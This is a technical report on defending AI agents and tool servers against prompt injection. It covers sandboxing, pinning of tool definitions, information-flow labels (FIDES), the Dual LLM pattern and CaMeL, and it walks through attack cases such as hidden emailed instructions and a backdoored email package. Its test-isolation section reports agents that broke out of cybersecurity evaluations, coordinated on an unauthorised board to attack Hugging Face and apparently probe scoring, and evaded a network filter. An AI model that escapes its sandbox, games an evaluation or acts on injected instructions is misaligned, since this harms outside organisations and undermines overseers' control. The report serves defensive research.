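A programming mistake can also let a server do more than its description suggests. *My Credentials, Please* investigated whether an attacker who influences a tool's arguments can make the tool open files unrelated to its job. One example was Anthropic's server for Git, a system that programmers use to track changes to a project. The server's tool for adding files did not check that they belonged to the project, so it could copy a private key from elsewhere on the computer into the project's records. Another tool would then display the key as a pending change. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

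To confirm such flaws, the researchers placed a fake credential outside the area each tool should need. They made the harmful call without a sandbox, then a harmless call inside a sandbox, and finally the harmful call inside the same sandbox. They confirmed 150 cases. In nearly all of them, the first call returned the fake credential, the harmless call worked normally, and the sandbox kept the credential out of the last reply. This is good evidence that a sandbox can block such reads without breaking the tool. We can't use it to estimate how often a sandbox would succeed, because the researchers counted only cases that passed all three tests.

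They also found that 787 of 4,806 servers (16.4%) could handle files although their category gave no obvious reason to do so. They treat this only as a reason to look more closely, since many harmless programs save data to disk.

Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, tested running servers for leaks. They put recognisable strings into files, settings and tool arguments, then searched for those strings in the text that a model would receive. They could run 33 of 100 code repositories this way, and the strings appeared in the output of 12 of those. Some of these findings may be harmless, because a tool that repeats its own argument also counts. The method can also miss leaks if a server encrypts the data before returning it.

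Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, analysed the code of 222 servers without running it and found at least one known type of weakness in 191. Some of these weaknesses may not be exploitable, but a designer would be unwise to assume that a typical server has no flaws just because its author is well-meaning.

### Pinning tool definitions

When a user approves a tool, the host can pin its definition, which means recording it and refusing to use a different one later. The host computes a hash of the tool's name, description and parameter schema. A hash is a short code that will almost certainly change if any character of the input changes. Each time the host fetches the definitions, it recomputes the hashes and withholds any tool whose hash differs until someone has reviewed the change. This gives some protection against what Zong and colleagues call a rug pull, in which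 a tool changes its behaviour in a later version.

Pinning takes work to maintain because legitimate updates also change the hash, and the hash doesn't show whether a change is a corrected spelling or a hidden instruction. If a company uses 50 servers and each changes a definition once a month, someone has to review 50 changes a month, nearly all of them harmless, and may soon start approving them unread. Some updates are also urgent. Anthropic fixed another flaw in its Git server by removing a tool that could create a project anywhere on the computer. A host that pins the full list of tools would treat that fix as a suspicious change.

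The code behind a tool can change even when its definition is pinned. If the server runs on the user's own machine, the user can also pin the program's version, which blocks malicious updates but also blocks fixes. Anyone who pinned the Git server to a version from before its January 2026 release would still have the flaw in the tool for adding files. A remote server's operator can change its code at any time, and the host has no way to check. Pinning also preserves a description that was already malicious when the user approved it.

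### What remains after isolation

A malicious server keeps whatever the agent sends it, even if the company gives each server its own context and sandbox, limits its network access and pins its tool definitions. An email server, for example, has to receive the text of a message to send it. Isolation limits what else the server can reach, but nobody can take back the data it already has, so the host has to reduce the harm beforehand by sending each server only what its job requires.

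The server can also return false answers. Wu and colleagues built two ride-booking applications, one of which contained an instruction to add $10 to its competitor's fare. The instruction worked in VanillaGPT but failed in IsolateGPT, where the malicious application could not influence the other's answer. The malicious application could still have quoted a false price for its own rides, however. Likewise, a malicious supplier database could give the office assistant an attacker's bank account number in place of the supplier's. This answer contains no instruction for a filter to find. A label could mark it as coming from an untrusted source, but would not show whether the account number is correct.

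Many servers hold their own credentials, such as a key to a customer database. The server's operator can use that key even when the agent has requested nothing. This use does not pass through the host, so neither the user's approval nor a monitor on the agent's calls can stop it. The service that issued the key may detect it, or the company can cancel the key if it becomes suspicious for other reasons.

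*First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (Koi Security, 2025) describes an attack through postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial delivery service. Fifteen versions worked as described. The next added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the attacker. The attack needed no access beyond what the server's job required. A network allow-list would not have stopped it, because the copies went out through Postmark, which the list would have had to permit. Pinning the tool's definition would not have helped either, because the change was in the code. Pinning an earlier version of the package would have protected users.

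### Test environments that were not isolated

All these measures depend on the boundary working as designed. In 2026, AI companies found several times that it did not, even in tests of their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, where isolation is especially important.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were misconfigured, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). One model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. The earliest incidents were in April.

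OpenAI had a larger failure between July 11 and 13, when agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. The board was an unmediated channel between the agents, so in practice they formed one large domain, though the test's designers may have regarded each agent as a separate one.

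Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

Network limits failed at OpenAI again on September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and by September 25 had said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools.

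## Labels on data and the rules that use them

Separate contexts protect the payroll file only while no text passes between them, and many useful tasks need text to pass. Information-flow control allows this by labelling data with where it came from and who may read it. Software keeps the labels with the data as it moves and uses them to allow or refuse each tool call. Because these decisions depend only on the labels, the software doesn't have to recognise an attack, and making a hidden instruction more persuasive doesn't help the attacker.

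Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES on this principle.

### Integrity, confidentiality and the join

An integrity label records whether an untrusted party could have influenced a piece of data. Its simplest version has two values, T (trusted) and U (untrusted). A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and its simplest version has the values L (low, or public) and H (high, or secret).

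The values have an order, written ⊑, which runs from less to more restrictive, so T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both:

T ⊔ U = U  and  L ⊔ H = H

One untrusted sentence makes a whole document untrusted, and one secret figure makes it secret. The labels form a kind of ordered set that mathematicians call a lattice, and Dorothy Denning applied lattices to information flow in 1976.

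A full label is a pair, and the software joins each half separately. A public web page has the label (U, L) and the payroll file has (T, H). Text that draws on both has the label (U, H), the most restrictive of the four possible pairs.

Two levels of secrecy are too few for most companies, since a salary may be secret from a contractor but not from the payroll clerk. A confidentiality label can instead be the set of people who may read the data, and the join is then the intersection of the sets. Take two documents that the personnel officer wants to summarise together:

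- payroll file: {officer, manager, clerk}
- project memo: {officer, manager, contractor}
- summary of both: {officer, manager, clerk} ∩ {officer, manager, contractor} = {officer, manager}

The clerk may read one source and the contractor may read the other, but neither may read the summary. A smaller set of readers is more restrictive, so *S* ⊑ *R* means that *R* is a subset of *S*. Integrity labels can also be sets, listing everyone who could have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union, because anyone who could write to either source could have influenced the result.

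### How the software tracks labels

FIDES adds labels to the agent loop. In its basic form, the loop works like this:

1. The developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request enter the context. By default they are trusted and public.
2. The model reads the context and proposes a call. The software gives the call, and each of its arguments, the label of the whole context.
3. Ordinary code, with no language model in it, compares these labels with the policy for that tool. If the call fails the check, the software refuses it and can tell the model, which may then try something else.
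4. If the call passes, the tool runs. Its result takes the join of the labels on the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read. Whatever the tool writes to the store takes the same label.
5. The software appends the result to the context, replaces the context's label with ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(result), and returns to step 2.

Step 2 deliberately assumes that everything in the context influences everything the model produces, because text can influence the output without any of its words appearing there. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may summarise or translate what it reads, or let the text decide which tool it calls. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, in which software identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, but they leave it out of FIDES for simplicity.

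A join never makes a label less restrictive, so a context that has become untrusted stays untrusted until the software starts a new one. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled policies for relaxing labels among the field's unmet needs.

The payroll theft shows how quickly the label changes. Suppose the company labels emails from staff as trusted and emails from outside as untrusted. It treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, as Costa and colleagues do in their tests. The ten ordinary emails came from different colleagues and went to the officer and her manager, while the hostile one went only to the officer.

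| What enters the context | Its own label | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | T, everyone | T, everyone |
| Ten emails from colleagues | T, {officer, manager} once joined | T, {officer, manager} |
| The hostile email | U, {outside sender, officer} | U, {officer} |
| The payroll file | T, {officer, manager, clerk} | U, {officer} |

### The two rules

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The trusted-context rule applies to consequential calls. If a call *f* has the label ℓ(*f*) and its arguments have the labels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, the software allows it only if

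ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, anything)

In the basic loop all these labels equal the context's label, so the model must have read nothing untrusted before it proposed the call.

The permitted-readers rule applies to calls that send data out. If the data has the label (anything, *S*) and the recipients are the set *R*, the software allows the call only if

*R* ⊆ *S*

Every recipient must be someone who may already read the data.

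In the theft, the call to read_payroll passes because it doesn't change or send anything, so the salaries reach the context. The attack then fails at the call to send_email, which breaks the trusted-context rule because the context is untrusted, and the permitted-readers rule because the auditor's address is not in {officer}.

The same two checks fail for the summary the officer asked for. The context is still untrusted, and her manager may not read anything derived from the hostile email because the manager did not receive it. Any stranger could block the task by sending one email, even a harmless one. FIDES avoids some of these refusals by storing untrusted text in hidden variables, outside the planner's context.

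With the permitted-readers rule alone, an attacker can still control the agent. The hidden paragraph could instruct the assistant to delete the inbox, which the rule doesn't block because no data is sent. It could also instruct the assistant to email the officer, a permitted reader, a link whose address contains the salaries. The salaries would then leave the company when she clicked the link. In their tests, Costa and colleagues therefore blocked any message containing an untrusted link.

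The trusted-context rule alone doesn't stop an agent from disclosing private data when there is no attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. The rule allows the email because no outsider influenced the context. The disclosure is the model's mistake, although Costa and colleagues suggest that a disclosure made in a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. The permitted-readers rule would block the email because the colleagues aren't permitted to read the appointment.

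A designer can require one rule, either of them, or both:

| Context | Recipients | Trusted-context rule alone | Permitted-readers rule alone | Either rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | All permitted | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted | Some not permitted | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Untrusted | All permitted | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Untrusted | Some not permitted | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

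Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with prompt injections. They wrote policies for 27 tools. They required a trusted context for 21 of these, including tools that make payments or delete data. Five tools that write or send text, such as send_email, had to satisfy at least one of the two rules. Only the tool that adds participants to a calendar event had to satisfy both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Microsoft, also requires sending tools to satisfy at least one of the two rules.

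This choice lets a user deliberately send private data to someone new, but it also allows the calendar mistake. An attacker can also make the agent send a message to people who are already allowed to read its contents. In the tests, injected instructions could still make the agent post such messages in a chat channel or create a calendar event with no participants. AgentDojo scored these as successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues did not, because the policy permitted them and no private data leaked. A company might still consider such a message an attack if it were, for example, a false notice about payday.

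### Explicit secrecy

The formal guarantee behind the confidentiality labels comes from older work on taint tracking, which follows marked data through a program. *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways a program can leak a secret. In an explicit flow, the program copies or computes with the secret, as in `public := secret + 1`. In an implicit flow, the secret only determines which code the program runs, as in `if secret = 0 then public := 1 else public := 2`. Taint tracking follows only explicit flows.

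To apply this to an agent, let *d* be the contents of the data store that the tools share. Write *d*₁ =ʟ *d*₂ if two stores contain the same public data, whatever their secrets. Start the agent with the store *d*₁, stop it at any point, and let *g* be the function that performs the same calls, with the same arguments, on whatever store it is given. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every *d*₁ and every such *g*,

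*d*₁ =ʟ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) =ʟ *g*(*d*₂), for all *d*₂

In words, if we replay the agent's calls on a store with different secrets, an outsider must see exactly the same public effects.

Non-interference is the more familiar standard. It compares two fresh runs of the agent, in which the model may choose different calls because it has read different secrets. If run(*d*) is everything an outsider can observe when the agent starts with *d*, non-interference requires that

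*d*₁ =ʟ *d*₂ implies run(*d*₁) = run(*d*₂)

Suppose the office assistant also has a tool that books meeting rooms in a calendar all staff can see. The officer asks it to check the payroll file, then book the small room if one person has been underpaid or the large room if several have. The assistant books the large room. If we replay that booking with a different payroll file, the calendar looks the same, so explicit secrecy holds. If we rerun the whole task with a file in which only one person has been underpaid, the assistant books the small room, so non-interference fails. A colleague who knows about the request learns one bit of information about the payroll.

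The order of calls can also reveal information. Three visible calls can come in 3! = 6 orders, which convey up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. These amounts are small, but they add up over many calls, as with the job titles that crossed from the payroll domain to the web.

Non-interference would close this channel, but Costa and colleagues judge it too restrictive. An agent that had called any tool that may read a secret could no longer call any tool that may have a public effect. For example, after opening the payroll file, the assistant couldn't book a room for any reason.

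Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that the weaker standard is often good enough. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) studied security problems in JavaScript and found that lightweight taint analysis was enough for most of them, though some privacy-related code needed more. This may not apply to agents. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially risky when an attacker controls the code and can choose which flows to exploit, and a prompt injection gives an attacker some of that control.

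The trusted-context rule limits the danger because the software checks the label of the call itself as well as the labels of the data in it. Cai and colleagues argue that labels miss an attack in which a poisoned search result makes the model choose a different tool. That may be true of the baseline they call FIDES, which looks for known paths between tools. In the loop that Costa and colleagues describe, the search result makes the context untrusted, and the software then refuses any call that requires a trusted context. An attacker can still influence other calls, including those that reveal a secret only through which call the model chooses.

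*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tracks labels through the branches of a plan as well as through its data. Its information-flow checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of this drop to integrity checks on untrusted tool results, so it doesn't measure the effect of tracking branches alone.

Explicit secrecy, applied literally, also misses secrets that the model copies into a tool call's arguments. If the model calls a tool that attaches the payroll file by name, replaying the call with different salaries produces a different email, so the definition is violated. But if the model reads the salaries and types them into the body of an email, they become part of the call's arguments. The replayed email is then the same whatever the file contains, so the definition is satisfied even though the salaries have leaked. Schoepe and colleagues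 suggest treating every part of a system that directly contains secrets as data, which for an agent would include the context. The tracking loop does label the context, so the permitted-readers rule refuses both emails, although the literal definition rules out only the first.

A program can satisfy non-interference but violate explicit secrecy, so non-interference is not strictly the stronger property. Schoepe and colleagues give the example `if secret = 0 then print secret else print 0`, which always prints 0 and so reveals nothing. It violates explicit secrecy because it runs `print secret` when the secret is 0, and replaying that command with another secret prints something else.

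Some harms fall outside both the definition and the rules. Costa and colleagues assume that a model always gives the same response to the same input, and they leave out side channels such as timing. They also treat the final answer to the user as inconsequential, so a hostile review can still make a travel assistant recommend the attacker's hotel. The software could, however, show the user that the answer is untrusted.

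### The premises

For their guarantee, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planner's model and the tools' code are trustworthy, that the data is labeled correctly, and that the policies are correct. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are honest.

Labelling data correctly was easier in the tests than it would be in a company. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from, which a company has to guess. If the company trusts all emails from staff, the hidden paragraph gets a trusted label when a colleague forwards the hostile email. Costa and colleagues also consider letting a classifier relabel a document as trusted if it finds no injection, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

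Some tools supply no labels. *APPA* (2026), a related design, accepts partial labels for such tools and handles them conservatively, so any call that passes with partial labels would also pass with complete ones.

A label also has to stay with its data through storage and retrieval. Cai and colleagues describe an agent that saves a confidential financial forecast in its memory and retrieves it three days later for a report. If the memory stores only the text, the retrieved forecast is no longer marked as confidential. Girrens and Wang store each result together with its label and restore both.

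A tool that mislabels its output can defeat the guarantee even if the checking code is correct. Suppose an attacker runs the web_search server and the host accepts the server's labels. The officer asks a question about employment law. The server returns a page containing the hidden paragraph and labels it (T, everyone), so the context stays trusted. The model reads the payroll file and proposes to email it to the auditor. If send_email has to satisfy only one rule, the trusted context is enough, and the email is sent with the salaries. If it has to satisfy both, the permitted-readers rule still stops the email, because read_payroll labelled the salaries correctly.

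A malicious sending tool can also bypass the permitted-readers rule. The software compares the permitted readers with the recipients named in the call. The postmark-mcp package sent a hidden copy of each email to an address that was not in the call's arguments, so the check would not have caught it.

The host can assign the labels itself and treat everything from an outside server as untrusted. In their tests, Costa and colleagues wrapped each tool to label its results. Tool descriptions can't be treated as untrusted in the same way. Since T ⊔ U = U, a single untrusted description would make the context untrusted from the start, and the software would refuse every call that requires a trusted context. The loop therefore still depends on the descriptions being honest.

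Girrens and Wang do drop it in one mode of their system. In that mode, the planner never sees the installed tools. It writes a plan using imaginary tools derived from the user's request, and the software then looks for installed tools that match. It often finds no match, and the task fails. Someone trustworthy must still configure the labels, the policies and the link between each tool's name and its program.

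The user's own messages are also a weak point, because they are trusted and public by default. If the officer types a colleague's salary into her request, the software will allow it in a web search. If she pastes in a stranger's text, the software will trust any instructions in it. Kolluri and colleagues also let the user endorse untrusted data, which means relabelling it as trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, she can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the email also contains a paragraph in white type, she may endorse that without seeing it.

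The policy has to classify every tool correctly. If the company lists web_search as a tool that only reads, neither rule applies to it, and a hidden instruction can make the assistant put a salary into a search query. Even with a correct policy, the trusted-context rule does not stop a model with tampered training from making a harmful call in a context that contains no hostile text. The permitted-readers rule would still limit where that model could send private data.

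### Deriving the rules from hazards

Doshi and colleagues propose using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to decide which data flows to forbid. Safety engineers use STPA on aircraft and autonomous vehicles to find hazards that arise when components interact, even if each component works as intended.

For the calendar agent, which can list events, update them and send emails, the analysis proceeds as follows:

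1. List the people affected, such as the user and the other people invited to an event.
2. List what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The others value timely notice, so another loss is a late update.
3. Find behaviour that could cause each loss, such as including private details in an email.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
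5. Turn each requirement into a specification that software can check.

The privacy requirement becomes a rule about labels. Event details are labeled private to the event's attendees, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data its recipient isn't allowed to see. The requirement for timely notice becomes a rule about sequence, under which the agent must follow every update with one email to each attendee.

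The software would then block some flows, require some, allow some without asking, and refer the rest to the user. For example, it would block private data from going into an email, but let the first notification after an update go out without asking whether it was necessary.

The Model Context Protocol does not reliably supply the labels these rules need. Doshi and colleagues say its annotations are minimal and optional, and that it advises clients to treat tools as untrusted. They would require each server to declare what its tools can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified. A dishonest server could still declare false labels, so they suggest using only trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels. They also hope that software may eventually check some labels against a tool's code.

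Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent written in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules and steps such as user confirmation, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. This supports the logic of the design for sequences up to that length. Doshi and colleagues did not test a running agent and had not yet built the program that would intercept its calls.

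The two specifications can also conflict if the software tracks labels as pessimistically as the basic FIDES loop does. Listing the user's events brings the medical appointment, which only the user may read, into the context. Everything the model writes afterwards is labeled private to the user. The privacy rule then forbids any email to a colleague, but the sequence rule requires one after each update. Doshi and colleagues suggest removing unrelated events from the context before the model writes the email, or asking the user to confirm what it may include.

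## Letting an agent use untrusted text without being steered by it

Once an agent has read one email from outside, the trusted-context rule blocks every later call in that context that pays, deletes or shares something. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task completion in AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and no attacker. An ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks when no software checked its calls, but only 37.5% when software enforced the rules. On the Slack tasks, which simulate a workplace chat program, the rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

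Few companies would accept losses on that scale, and most office work involves text from strangers. The designs below let an agent use such text while keeping all or most of it out of the planner's context.

### Hiding text from the planner

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which splits the agent between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but has no tools. Ordinary software between them stores the quarantined model's output in a named variable such as #summary. The privileged model can write the variable's name into a tool call, and the software fills in the contents when it runs the call. An instruction hidden in an email may corrupt what the quarantined model writes, but it can't make that model call a tool.

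FIDES builds on this pattern but hides less from the planner. Its software puts a piece of a tool's result into a variable only if that piece would make the context's label more restrictive. If a tool returns three emails, the planner might see their timestamps, with placeholders for the subjects and bodies. The planner can also inspect a variable, in which case the software copies the contents into the context, and the context becomes untrusted.

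With variables, a call and its arguments can have different labels. If the planner decides to send a message before it has read anything untrusted, the call is trusted, even though the body of the message may come from a stranger. The strict form of the trusted-context rule would still block that call because it also checks the labels of the arguments. In their tests, Costa and colleagues relaxed the rule to check only the label of the call itself.

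This relaxation gives up some protection. Suppose an accounts clerk asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and the quarantined model copies the account number out of an emailed attachment. The decision to pay is trusted, so the relaxed rule would let the payment through wherever the account number came from. A company can prevent this by setting a policy for each of a tool's arguments. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message.

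### Three emails under each planner

Suppose the personnel officer asks the office assistant to summarise her three latest emails and email the summary to her manager. Costa and colleagues work through nearly the same task, except that their assistant sends the summary as a chat message.

| Planner | Calls | What the planner has read before it sends | Relaxed trusted-context rule |
|---|---|---|---|
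| Basic | read_inbox, then send_email with a summary the planner wrote | All three emails | Refuse |
| Variables only | read_inbox, then inspect, then send_email with a summary the planner wrote | All three emails | Refuse |
| Variables and a quarantined model | read_inbox, then a request to the quarantined model to summarise #emails, then send_email with #summary | Names of variables | Allow |

Variables alone would be enough if she wanted the emails forwarded whole, because the planner could pass #emails to send_email without reading them. But a model has to read the emails to summarize them, and in the last row that model has no tools. If one of the emails contains the hidden paragraph about the payroll file, the only model that reads it can't open the file.

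The paragraph can still affect the summary. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A more careful attacker might have the model report that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the manager would receive this in a message from her own colleague. To prevent that, the company would have to require trusted arguments as well, and then the assistant couldn't send a summary of outside emails.

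### Tasks whose steps depend on the text

The quarantined model was enough for the summary because the assistant makes the same three calls whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. For a store of data *d*, let *A*(*d*) be the set of all sequences of calls and final answers that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every possible store:

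⋂ *A*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d*

Otherwise the task is data-dependent. For example, "Check my last three emails, and if anyone wants a meeting, put it in the calendar" requires a calendar call only if one of the emails contains a meeting request. A planner that sees only variable names cannot determine whether that call is needed.

FIDES handles this case with typed answers:

1. The planner calls read_inbox, and the software hides the emails in a variable.
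2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting, and specifies that the answer must be yes or no. The software enforces this while the model generates its answer, by blocking any output that doesn't fit.
3. The planner inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants, which go into a second variable.
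5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

The emails have now influenced the planner, so its context is no longer strictly trusted. FIDES therefore records each value's type alongside its label, and a company can write a policy that accepts untrusted yes-or-no values in the context of a consequential call. Costa and colleagues justify this exception by arguing that a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. It conveys at most one bit, and a choice among three tasks at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, while free text has no such limit.

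An attacker may need only one bit. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to look up a Paris hotel and book it if its rating is above 4. A hostile review could cause the quarantined model to answer yes, and the agent would make a booking that the attacker profits from. The limit also applies only to the choice of calls. In the calendar example, the details in step 4 come directly from the stranger's email, so the stranger can decide who gets the invitation unless the policy checks the participants.

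Typed answers stop working when nobody can list the possible next steps in advance. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that arrived by email, the tasks may require any of the agent's tools in any order. The planner has to read the list because the user wants the email to direct the agent. A malicious item on the list looks just like the real ones, and no label can show which items the user would have agreed to.

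Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand. About a fifth are data-dependent, ranging from 5% of the office tasks to 43.8% of the banking tasks. Several of the banking tasks ask the agent to open a bill or a letter and follow the instructions in it.

### CaMeL

FIDES plans one call at a time. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, fixes the whole plan before any tool runs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it as a concrete version of the Dual LLM pattern, in which the privileged model writes a program in Python from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. For the three emails, the program might be:

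```
emails  = read_inbox(3)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records which earlier values each new value came from. Before each tool call runs, the interpreter checks it against the company's policies, which could include the permitted-readers rule.

The program may contain branches, such as one that books a meeting if the quarantined model finds a request for one. Untrusted text can determine which branch runs, but it can't add a branch or a call. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, after an older idea in software security. FIDES is more flexible because its planner can inspect a variable and change its plan, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's plan can't depend on tool results in this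 way.

Fixing the plan early makes some ordinary tasks harder. The model has to write code to parse a tool's result before it has seen one, so developers must document the exact format of every result. The agent also fails if the need for another step becomes clear only from the data. An ordinary agent that opened a spreadsheet and found a reference to a second file could fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

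### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents. An orchestrator took the user's request and passed parts of it to a database agent and a notification agent, which could send emails and Slack messages.

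The user asked for a summary of all the job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email those details to an outside address. Neither the database agent's planner nor the orchestrator's planner saw the instruction, so it had no effect on them. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent, after the words "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

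Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that if agents can pass any tool's result to any other tool or agent, then every hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source can fail this way for some request.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent a plain-language message, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, which the planner can pass on but not read. The interpreter blocks a call to another agent if the message depends on the output of any tool, and it preserves the record of each variable's origin as the variable moves between agents. In the example, the notification agent would receive the message "Send the provided summary to Julie via Slack" and the summary itself as a variable.

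To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
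| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the benefit came from using CaMeL in each agent. The remaining 0.2% is about nine of 4,745 attacks, all of them cases of boundary laundering. The experiment therefore confirms that the flaw occurs but gives little idea of how often a determined attacker could exploit it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading this as immunity, because a large public competition with stronger attacks found some that worked against every leading model it tested.

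The researchers also tested how the defenses affect task completion, using 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. A company that already accepts CaMeL's lower completion rate would therefore lose few additional completed tasks by protecting a group of agents.

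Some of the failures were hard to notice. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones. The orchestrator's program, written before the reply arrived, then continued as normal.

The tests ran with data policies switched off, so they measure only whether attackers could add calls, not how well multi-CaMeL would stop an attacker from corrupting the contents of a planned call. The design also assumes a strict hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. It would need further work to handle agents that share a memory or write to each other freely. Multi-CaMeL also inherits a known flaw in the interpreter, which can label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it, so the check on messages may occasionally miss something.

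### What FIDES stops and what it costs

On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues used an attack that names the agent's actual tools. Without checks, it succeeded 152 times against the basic planner and 21 times against FIDES, whose planner sometimes inspected a hostile variable and followed the instructions in it. With checks on, AgentDojo's scoring still flagged three successes against FIDES, but the team reviewed them by hand and concluded that none was a real injection under their policies.

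The basic planner also had no real injections when the checks were on. Since the rules stop the attacks with either planner, the reason to use FIDES is that it completes more tasks under them. The table gives the share of tasks completed with no attack under way, averaged over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
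| Basic, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and about 16 more with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The exception was travel, where the basic planner did better with both models because many of those tasks use only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context.

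The paper's introduction reports that, with checks off, hiding text reduced task completion by only 6.3%, but that figure is for o1. With GPT-4o, completion fell by 23.7 points because the model often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare an unprotected agent with a fully protected one. Between those two, completion fell by about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1.

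Many of the remaining failures are refusals that the policy intends, such as refusing to make a payment based on instructions in an untrusted file. Some successes were lucky. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions should have decided this, but they were hidden from the planner. It saw only the amounts, judged a large payment suspicious, and changed the password.

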